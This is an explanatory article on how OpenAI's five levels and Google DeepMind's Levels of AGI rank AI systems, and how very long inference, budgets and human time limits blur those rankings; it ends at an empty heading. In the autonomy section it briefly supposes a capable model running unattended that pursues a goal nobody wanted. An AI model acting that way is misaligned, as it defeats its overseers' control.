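# Capability levels for AI systems and what very long inference does to them

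## What it means for an AI system to think for a long time

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers pay for computing during training, when the program adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, and during inference, when the finished model answers questions. For years nearly all the money went into training, and an answer from a chatbot cost less than a cent. Since 2024 developers have also used a great deal of computing to produce answers. Some systems now work on one problem for days or weeks, and their performance depends on how much their users will spend.

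Very long inference is work on a single problem that lasts from hours to months, by one run of a model or by many together. It complicates any statement about how capable a system is. Companies, research groups and governments rank AI systems by named levels, percentiles of human skill, hours of human work or thresholds of danger. They drew up most of these scales when adding test-time compute, the computing a system uses while working on a task, made little difference.

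### Tokens and chains of thought

Models read and write in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The model produces a token, adds it to the text so far and computes the next one from everything before it. The context window is the most text it can take into account at once.

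Each new token takes one pass through the network, so a model that has to answer immediately can put very little computation into a hard sum. If it writes out its working first, it gets another pass for every token of that working, and later steps can use the earlier ones. This written working is called a chain of thought. According to Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to 'Think'?*, Google researchers formally set out the method in 2022, when it only involved the user telling the chatbot to show its steps.

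OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. On the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. In *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, points to similar training at the Chinese company DeepSeek, where accuracy and answer length rose together. Much of the current argument about long inference originated with Brown.

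In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord separates two effects that arrived together with o1: training teaches the model better reasoning techniques, and inference lets it apply them for longer. Running a model for longer helps little if it lacks the ability to reason well. In a 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown compared a weak model to a pigeon, which will not get better at chess if it thinks for a thousand years. He doubted that reasoning would have helped GPT-2, a model from 2019, much at all. A year after the interview, he said that spending $10 million on GPT-3 would have achieved hardly more than spending $10. When GPT-2 and GPT-3 were current, evaluators could ignore the budget, the most a system may spend on a task, and lose very little.

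### Ways to spend more on one problem

The obvious way for an AI system to think for longer is to generate a longer chain of thought. *Budget forcing*, a technique in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), is a crude way to do this. When the model produces a stop signal, the software blocks it and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues reasoning. Accuracy keeps rising for a while, but long chains require much more computation. In the transformer, the standard design, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, and ten times the text requires about a hundred times the comparisons. According to *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), a model could reason for weeks only if the computation for each new token stayed bounded.

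Another way is to make many attempts and choose among the answers. OpenAI raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% to 83% by taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% by using a trained scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, and 362 points with 10,000 submissions, which was enough for a gold medal.

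A scaffold, the software around a model, can let the model run programs, look things up and keep notes in files that outlast the context window, so that a new run can continue the work when the window fills up. Brown describes a simple general-purpose scaffold that asks the model to list strategies for a problem and then has it try each one. In 2025 he called scaffolds a crutch that better models would make unnecessary, but in his 2026 slides he credits them with the longest runs, which last days or weeks. A scaffold can also set many copies of a model, usually called agents, to work on parts of the same problem and pass results to one another. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown counts these multi-agent methods among the things that raise scores further as inference grows.

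All these methods combine serial and parallel compute. In serial work, such as one long chain of thought, later steps depend on earlier ones. Parallel runs are independent, which saves time. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on competition mathematics with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A vote among 64 parallel attempts used about 946,000 tokens per problem, but the wait depended only on the longest attempt, which used about 32,000. Generating the attempts one after another and stopping once they agreed used 28% fewer tokens with the same accuracy, but made the wait more than twenty times as long.

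A weakness of parallel attempts is that they repeat one another. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the problems it often gets right, each further problem may need exponentially more attempts. The score then levels off under any practical budget.

Tokens, money and elapsed time are thus three different measures of a budget, and a system can use little of one and a lot of another. A short answer can be expensive, because OpenAI bills users for reasoning tokens that its models produce but don't show. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per problem. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same mathematics problems and measured the cost of every call in dollars. GLM-5 costs $3.20 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's Claude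 Opus 5.5 costs $20. But GLM-5 cost about 17 cents per problem and solved 65% of the problems, while Opus cost about 10 cents per problem and solved 95%.

### The capability curve

If a system's score depends on the budget, its natural description is a curve. The evaluation group METR (2026) writes this curve as s(x), the score at expenditure x, where x can be money, tokens or time. In many published curves, the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same number of points.

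Suppose a system scores 40% when it may spend $1 per task, and each factor of ten adds 10 points. Then

s(x) = 40 + 10 · log₁₀(x), with x in dollars.

The system scores 40% at $1 per task and gains 10 points each time spending rises tenfold, so it scores 50% at $10 and 70% at $1,000. The first 10-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the last costs an extra $900.

Charts usually hide how quickly the compute rises, because their horizontal axis is logarithmic and the curve appears as a straight line. Ord criticizes this in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). Brute force typically produces steady gains from exponentially rising compute, and *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that simply ran models thousands of times on each problem, found much the same lines as OpenAI published for o1. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the shape of its line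 could not show whether it did. A steeper line, or one that reaches a higher maximum, would be more convincing evidence of progress.

Every such line does bend eventually. A score cannot pass 100%, so the full curve looks like a stretched S, and the straight part typically runs from about 20% to about 80%. Some curves flatten much sooner. The budget beyond which more spending no longer raises the score is the plateau, and for older models evaluators could just keep going until they reached it. Brown said in June 2026, in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), that well-scaffolded models can now work for weeks on some benchmarks before they get there. (The UK AI Security Institute has measured several of these curves.)

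The curve relating a system's score to its thinking time is not fixed. It changes with the scaffold, and may also change with the budget the system expects. METR points out that an agent that expects a week may plan differently from one that expects a day, so it could score lower after the first day.

### Why checking matters

How much a model gains from thinking longer depends heavily on the kind of problem. Brown describes two extremes in the No Priors interview. One is recalling a fact, such as the date of Abraham Lincoln's birth. A model that does not know the date and cannot look it up may benefit from a moment's thought, but a week of thinking will not recover it. The other is sudoku. A model can fill the blanks with random digits, check whether the grid obeys the rules, and start again if it does not. With enough time, this method solves any sudoku.

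If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for a hundred attempts and over 99% for five hundred. But someone still has to identify the right answer. In sudoku, they can check each answer against the rules. Enough guesses at Lincoln's birthday will also include the correct date, but there is no way to tell which one it is from the guesses alone.

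The sudoku example also makes brute force look a little more workable than it is. A puzzle with 50 blanks can be filled in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways, too many for any computer to get through at random. Productive long runs need good guesses as well as quick checks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve.

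Yang and colleagues measured how well AI systems choose among candidate answers. They write the success rate as the chance that a correct answer is among the candidates times the chance of submitting a correct one when it is. In one test, five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. When the same model then read its three programs and chose one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. When software instead ran the same candidates on the examples in the problem statement and submitted whichever passed the most, 453 were correct. Much of that gap came from cases where the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the models' total to 437, still 16 fewer than running the examples.

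Where no such test exists, returns diminish sooner. *Large Language Monkeys* found that choosing answers by voting or learned scoring stops improving after several hundred samples, even though correct answers keep appearing among them. People disagree about how limiting this is. Amanda Bertsch, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that extra computing helps less with poems or translations, whose ranking is subjective. Brown's counterexample is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports well even though nobody can mark a report as simply right or wrong. This is decent evidence that models can learn to reason about such tasks, but it doesn't show whether a week of work produces a better report than an hour.

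Some tasks do not permit a second try, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot discard that attempt and start again. More inference can also lower performance. On tasks in simulated phone and web apps, Yang and colleagues had the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stop every two steps to review its own work, which raised the cost by half and lowered the success rate from 49% to 34%.

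### From three minutes to three weeks

OpenAI planned for long inference from the start. On the day of o1's release, Brown wrote that the model thought for seconds and that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days, even weeks (statement reproduced on the reference page *o1*, 2024). In the 2025 Latent Space interview, he said the steps would go from three minutes to three hours, then three days, then three weeks.

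Brown named two obstacles to having models think for longer. The first is cost, since each increase in thinking time multiplies the bill and there is a limit to what anyone will pay. He added that models were also getting more out of the same computing, so costs need not grow as fast as what people want the models to do. The second is time. Researchers improve a model by running an experiment, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. If the model takes three weeks to respond, each round takes at least that long. Some experiments can run side by side, but many have to wait for the one before. Brown considered this delay the strongest argument for expecting slow progress in AI.

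Thinking times have grown roughly as Brown hoped. His 2026 slides list seconds for o1, minutes for its successor o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for scaffolds. Longer runs have also made models harder to evaluate. The only sure way to learn what a model can do in six months is to run it for six months, and by Brown's account OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months.

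Brown concluded in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* that one score per model is the wrong way to report results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly objects that a single number doesn't show how much computing the agent was allowed to use. Capability levels have the same defect because they assign one rank to a whole system. If a model performs at one level on a budget of $10 and at a higher one on $10,000, it is unclear what it means to say that the model has reached either level.

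## OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI has its own scale that ranks whole systems in this way. Its leaders presented the scale at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* made it public two days later. Bloomberg got the details from a company spokesperson and also reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each level in one line. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats those definitions. The document and Bloomberg's article differ slightly, and some of the differences matter.

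| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can talk with people in ordinary language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can act for a user over several days |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
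| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. At the same meeting they demonstrated a research project with GPT-4 that, in their view, showed human-like reasoning. They described the scale as a work in progress and planned to ask employees, investors and the board for comments. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes a 23 July post on X in which the company wrote that the levels would "help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" and promised to share more soon.

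Two months later, after the release of o1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the model's reasoning had taken the company to the beginning of level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024).

### What the levels measure

The names of the levels describe different kinds of things. A chatbot is something people use by talking to it, while reasoning is a skill. In Bloomberg's version, an agent qualifies by how long it works and an innovator by what it produces. An organization is a social unit that can be as small as a corner shop or as large as a space agency. None of the reported definitions includes a test, a pass mark or a budget.

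In Bloomberg's description of Level 2, the human has no tools, but it is unclear whether the AI must also do without them. The description also gives no time limit for either. A physicist with a pencil and ten minutes would be much easier to match than the same physicist with a month. The AI's conditions matter too, since o1 reached the gold-medal standard in the informatics olympiad only with 10,000 submissions per problem. Anyone judging whether it solved problems at a human level would first have to decide whether that run counts.

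The duration in level 3 is also awkward because it measures the machine's own working time. A slow agent that takes three days over a job meets the definition more easily than a fast one that finishes it in an hour. Twenty agents working in parallel might do several days' work in a morning. The definition also doesn't require the actions to succeed. At level 4, the two versions have quite different requirements. A program that finds the right paper for a chemist arguably aids in invention, but it hasn't come up with anything new.

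Journalists noticed the vagueness at once. Axios suggested that AI companies might only be replacing one vague term with another, since "reasoning" could be as hard to define as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal the levels were supposed to lead to. OpenAI defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the term appears nowhere on the scale, so it was unclear whether AGI meant level 4, level 5 or something higher. She also saw a commercial reason for the omission. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. A scale that marked exactly where AGI began would have made the board's decision harder to control.

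The best defence of the levels is that they describe roles and OpenAI never meant them as a measuring instrument. Each role is defined by what a person can hand over to the machine: a conversation, a hard question, an errand, a search for something new, or a whole business. Investors and board members can understand that without knowing what a benchmark is. Bloomberg and Axios compared the scale to the levels for self-driving cars, which likewise sort vehicles by how much of the driving is left to a human. Altman gave a similar reason for the levels in the question session at OpenAI's 2024 developer conference, included in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). He said the word AGI had become overloaded, so the company was trying to stop treating it as one general thing and used the levels instead.

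This is a fair defence of the names. It works less well for the numbers, because OpenAI also said the levels would track progress, and its executives used them to report where the company stood. For that purpose, outsiders need a way to check that a system has moved from one level to the next.

### Whether the levels come in order

As soon as the Bloomberg report came out, one critic doubted that AI systems would have to reach the levels in the order their numbers suggest. Many people can run errands for someone for days without being able to solve doctoral-level problems, and many shops and taxi firms operate without any employee with a doctorate. If humans can be agents or organizations without being level 2 reasoners, it isn't obvious why machines would have to reach level 2 first.

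Long inference gives another reason for doubt. Suppose a model can only read a problem and reason towards an answer, as level 2 describes. With a little inference, it solves textbook exercises. With ten thousand times more, it can try many approaches, discard the ones that fail and build on the ones that work. If it solves a problem that nobody has solved before, the answer is a discovery, and the system's output makes it an innovator at level 4. Yet it has not acted for a user in the outside world, as level 3 requires, and the model itself hasn't changed.

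Events in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said in September that the company's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Yet in October, without human help, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So level 4 results arrived while agents were still unreliable on tasks of a few hours. The comparison is imperfect because a proof is much easier to check than a messy experiment, but that difference is a reason to expect levels 3 and 4 to arrive in a different order in different fields.

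Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Szymon Sidor said on the company's podcast that they wanted systems able to work on a problem for hours or even days, in order to automate parts of research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to build AI systems that can work on problems*, they expected this to need far more computing power than most users have. If they are right, the same model could be a reasoner for one customer and an innovator for another who has more computing power.

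Level 5 is even easier to confuse with a large budget. Hundreds of agents working on one project already look like an organization from the outside, but whether they do an organization's work depends on who sets the goals and who notices when the project has gone wrong.

The first three levels do roughly match the order in which OpenAI built chatbots, reasoners and agents. In September 2024 Altman predicted that level 2 would make level 3 possible "relatively quickly", and by 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using agents every day. Training models to reason seems to have been a step towards agents that can carry out a plan.

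### Human level or superintelligence

Another early objection was that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although the press had presented the scale as a path to human-level AI. The objection used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. Such an intellect might think like a human but much faster, think better than a human, or combine many lesser minds. An AI that solves doctoral problems in seconds seems to qualify by its speed, one that invents what humans have not may qualify by thinking better, and an AI organization seems to qualify by combining minds.

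One reply is that the definitions require much less. An AI reaches Level 2 by doing basic tasks as well as a person with a doctorate, which is far below the level of the best human minds. People invent things all the time, and an AI that ran a grocery shop would do the work of an organization without being superintelligent. The critic anticipated this reply and argued that if every level stays within the human range, the five levels are different uses of AI, and there is no reason to rank an organization above a reasoner.

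A system's level can change with long inference, but both sides treat it as fixed, and OpenAI's scale doesn't account for the change. If somebody pays for more computing, the same model can run on faster chips or in a thousand copies, and so move from a human pace towards what Bostrom calls speed or collective superintelligence.

The nearest thing to a reply from OpenAI came two years later, when Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". He wrote that an AI could become very useful or very dangerous by matching enough human abilities, without matching all of them. He added that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A system that develops this unevenly could be far above human level at one thing and below it at another, so neither "human-level" nor "superintelligent"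 would describe it well. This argument helps with the objection, but it also undermines level 2, which is defined by comparison with a human.

### From the levels to a research intern

By 2026 OpenAI had largely stopped using the numbered levels in public accounts of its progress. Altman had already given a timetable by year in May 2025, with assistants first, then research in 2026 and the physical world in 2027. In TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, he and Pachocki speak of a "third phase" for the company, which is different from level 3. *An Alien Mind* doesn't mention the five levels. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In *Research acceleration*, Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

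Altman gave dates for the new goal on a livestream in October 2025. He called it plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

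This definition is better than any of the five levels because it specifies a kind of work and a degree of supervision, and it measures duration by a human's working time, so a system doesn't rate higher for running slowly. It still doesn't specify a success rate or a budget. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

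The measurements themselves are mixed. For September's report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and left out the cases whose outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight human hours had needed at least one intervention. A second report followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without help:

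| Time the task would take a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Those are large gains in seven months, and the second row roughly matches Patwardhan's statement in September that models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks alone. But an agent that fails at about two out of three such tasks without help would need a lot of supervision as an intern. The rates also only cover tasks of up to one working day, while the definition refers to a few days.

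It is hard to tell what caused the improvement. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have learned what to delegate while the models improved. The median researcher's daily inference use also rose, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October at OpenAI's list prices. Some of that money may have paid for longer attempts at each task, and some for running more agents at once. Without the cost per task, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from higher spending.

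OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this number shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

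On a generous reading, OpenAI hit its first target on time. Its agents carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, sometimes long ones, often enough that researchers pay heavily to use them. The March 2028 target is more ambitious. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input. In September, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote at OpenAI, and people still chose the priorities. The staff OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

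## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, eight months before OpenAI's staff meeting, researchers at Google DeepMind published a more exact scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024) ranks AI systems by the share of skilled humans they outperform. The paper's latest revision is from September 2025. One of its eight authors is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularize the term AGI.

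A percentile gives evaluators something to check, which OpenAI's levels do not. But the share of people a system outperforms depends on how much compute the system may use and how much time the people get, and the scale doesn't specify either.

### Performance and generality

The scale has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is measured against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

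| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where humans do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models for short essays and simple code | None yet |
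| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" calls these placements approximate. Most of the examples date from 2023. The 2025 revision renamed level 4, which had been "Virtuoso".

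A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple programs at a Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so "Levels of AGI" rated them Emerging AGI. The paper judged that Competent AGI best fitted many older definitions of AGI, while OpenAI's definition was closer to Exceptional AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore have different levels in mind.

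In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied the scale to the models of early 2026 and still rated them Emerging. They were expert at coding tasks that took several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in September 2026 after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

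The scale could not have settled the argument, because it has no benchmark. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual humans also fail at some things. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because an evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Another weakness is that the scale has only two values for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this and proposed five degrees instead.

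### The six principles

Morris and colleagues arrived at their scale by comparing nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI. They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system need not think like a human or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance. A chatbot that will discuss anything but is often wrong does not qualify.
3. Test cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities add to generality, but a system can be an AGI without them.
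4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody uses it for them.
5. Choose tasks that people value in the real world, even when they are hard to score automatically. The authors call this ecological validity.
6. Describe the path to AGI in stages, not a single endpoint.

Of the nine proposals, only the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's came with a sum of money and a time limit. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues thought this too narrow, and they worried about giving a system no goal except profit. The $100,000 was starting capital, and the test, as they describe it, doesn't limit how much computing the system may use to decide how to invest the money.

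### Why autonomy has its own scale

A separate scale describes how much of a task people hand over to the system. The paper gives examples of new risks at each level.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A human does everything | Those that exist already |
| 1. Tool | A human controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
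| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human asks | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and agree on goals | Treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
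| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Expert" here means a role, and has nothing to do with the 90th percentile.

Morris and colleagues separate ability from autonomy because ability only makes certain uses possible, and people then choose among them. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner will still have to drive without help to pass a driving test. The risks also depend on how people choose to use a model. Users may trust a very capable model too much when it answers their questions, while the same model running unattended could pursue a goal nobody wanted. OpenAI's five levels mix ability and autonomy, since an agent ranks above a reasoner because it acts for its user, whether or not it reasons better.

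"Levels of AGI" predicted that full autonomy would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. That now looks too cautious as a forecast of what people would attempt, given how much work OpenAI's researchers handed to agents in 2026.

Very long inference makes the two scales harder to separate in practice. A user can read every answer from a chatbot, but hardly anyone will check each step of a week-long run, so longer runs tend to give the system more autonomy. The harm a system could do still depends on what it can access. A model that works on a proof for a week on an isolated computer has fewer ways to do harm than one that spends an hour in somebody's email account.

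### Potential at which budget?

It is sensible to judge a system by its potential, because laws, ethical concerns or public opinion may keep it off the market without changing what it can do. But what a system can do depends on its inference budget. With an unlimited budget, even random guessing would rank at the top of the scale for sudoku.

Suppose a system is at the 60th percentile of skilled adults when it may spend $1 per task, and at the 95th when it may spend $1,000. It is Competent on the small budget and Expert on the large one. If the percentile rises evenly with the logarithm of the budget, then

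p(x) = 60 + (35/3) · log₁₀(x), with x in dollars.

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about 12 percentile points, and the system reaches the Expert level at about $370 per task. If most cognitive tasks followed the same curve, the system would be Competent AGI for a user who can spend $100 per task and Expert AGI for one who can spend $500.

The inference budget matters for the risks too. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job displacement, as machines become good enough to substitute for workers in more industries. A system that costs $370 to do a task at that level won't displace people who charge $50 for it. For a danger such as designing a weapon, the larger budget may be the relevant one, because an attacker might be willing to pay $1,000.

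OpenAI's entry in the 2024 informatics olympiad came close to this example. Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored at the 49th percentile, just short of Competent, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach the gold-medal standard. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) counts 34 gold medalists among 366 contestants, so gold means roughly the top 9%, or Expert. OpenAI wrote that the higher score demonstrated "the model's potential".

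The comparison does not isolate the effect of extra compute, because the system also generated 10,000 candidate programs per problem in the official run. The main change was how many of them the judges would grade. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. On the 2025 olympiad problems, one model scored 439 points within 2,000 generated answers and 508 within 5,000. Both scores were high enough for gold, so the extra answers raised the score without changing the medal.

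The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the budget. OpenAI's olympiad system, with its full selection method, was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It was only average among the olympiad's contestants, who are school students their countries select for exceptional ability. Neither group is a sample of skilled adults, and "Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how to draw one.

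Morris and colleagues noted that a system's level in practice can be lower than its level in theory. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory, because its images were better than most people could draw, but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users didn't know how to write prompts that got the best out of it. They therefore wanted benchmarks to approximate deployed performance, which is in some tension with their principle of judging potential. Skilled prompting and a large budget both bring out ability that ordinary users won't see, and the principles don't specify how much prompting skill or budget an evaluator should supply.

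### How long the humans get

A system's percentile also depends on how much time the human comparison group gets. If the system scores s(x) at budget x, its percentile is P(x, t), the share of skilled adults who score below s(x) when each has time t. A larger budget x usually raises P, and a larger t usually lowers it. A reader of Todd's post made a similar objection to every definition that refers to human ability, saying that this ability varies enormously with the tools and time people get.

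*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how time affects people's accuracy on questions about pictures, a task for which Morris and colleagues had listed one system, PaLI, as Competent. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, and read the question only afterwards, answered 67% correctly. People who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked answered 81% correctly. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the first group, but only six beat the second. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

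The ranking can reverse on longer tasks. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and human researchers tried to replicate published AI research. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. Newer models can keep working for much longer, so the time at which humans overtake the model has probably changed. Evaluators reporting a percentile would still need to state how long the model and the humans had worked when they were scored. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, already requires developers to disclose how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use.

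Giving an AI system and a human the same time doesn't make their efforts equal. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes an AI entry in the 2026 informatics olympiad that followed the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as human contestants. In the final round, its developers still had it generate 1,000 candidate programs per problem because they had the computing power, while human contestants had to work alone.

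### Three possible repairs

The simplest repair is to state a budget with each level, such as "Competent at $1 per task". Some contests and benchmarks already come close to this. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the company's agent placed first against 804 humans and used $1,300 of computing. Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* describes a benchmark that draws on past contests of the same kind and gives models a fixed time to improve their answers, though a time limit alone still allows many copies to work at once. A stated budget makes results comparable, but someone has to choose the figure, and it goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. A system could then rise a level without any change to the model, because $1 would buy more computing. A low figure also doesn't show what the system could do for a user with more to spend, which is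 the potential Morris and colleagues wanted to measure.

Another fix is to set the system's budget to what a skilled human would cost for the same task, an idea close to METR's expenditure horizon. Suppose the task in the earlier example takes a person four hours. At $50 an hour, the system gets $200, reaches about the 87th percentile and is rated Competent. At $100 an hour, it gets $400 and is rated Expert, so the system's rating rises with the human's wage. Matching costs is useful to an employer who wants to know which worker does better for the same money. It works badly for tasks no human can do, because there is no wage to match, and for dangerous tasks where somebody would pay far above the normal wage.

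Evaluators could also report a level for each budget. The system in the example would be Competent from $1 and Expert from about $370, and would not reach Exceptional by $1,000. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports the number of problems solved at each cost up to $2 per problem. A set of levels is less convenient than a single word. There may also be no overall ranking, since one system may be better at $1 and another at $1,000. Testing at large budgets is expensive, and performance above the largest budget tested remains uncertain. This is still the best of the three repairs, because a reader who prefers a fixed budget or a human wage can look up either one on the curve. Evaluators would also have to state the humans' time.

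METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) instead uses human working time as the unit of measurement.

### Later definitions by component abilities

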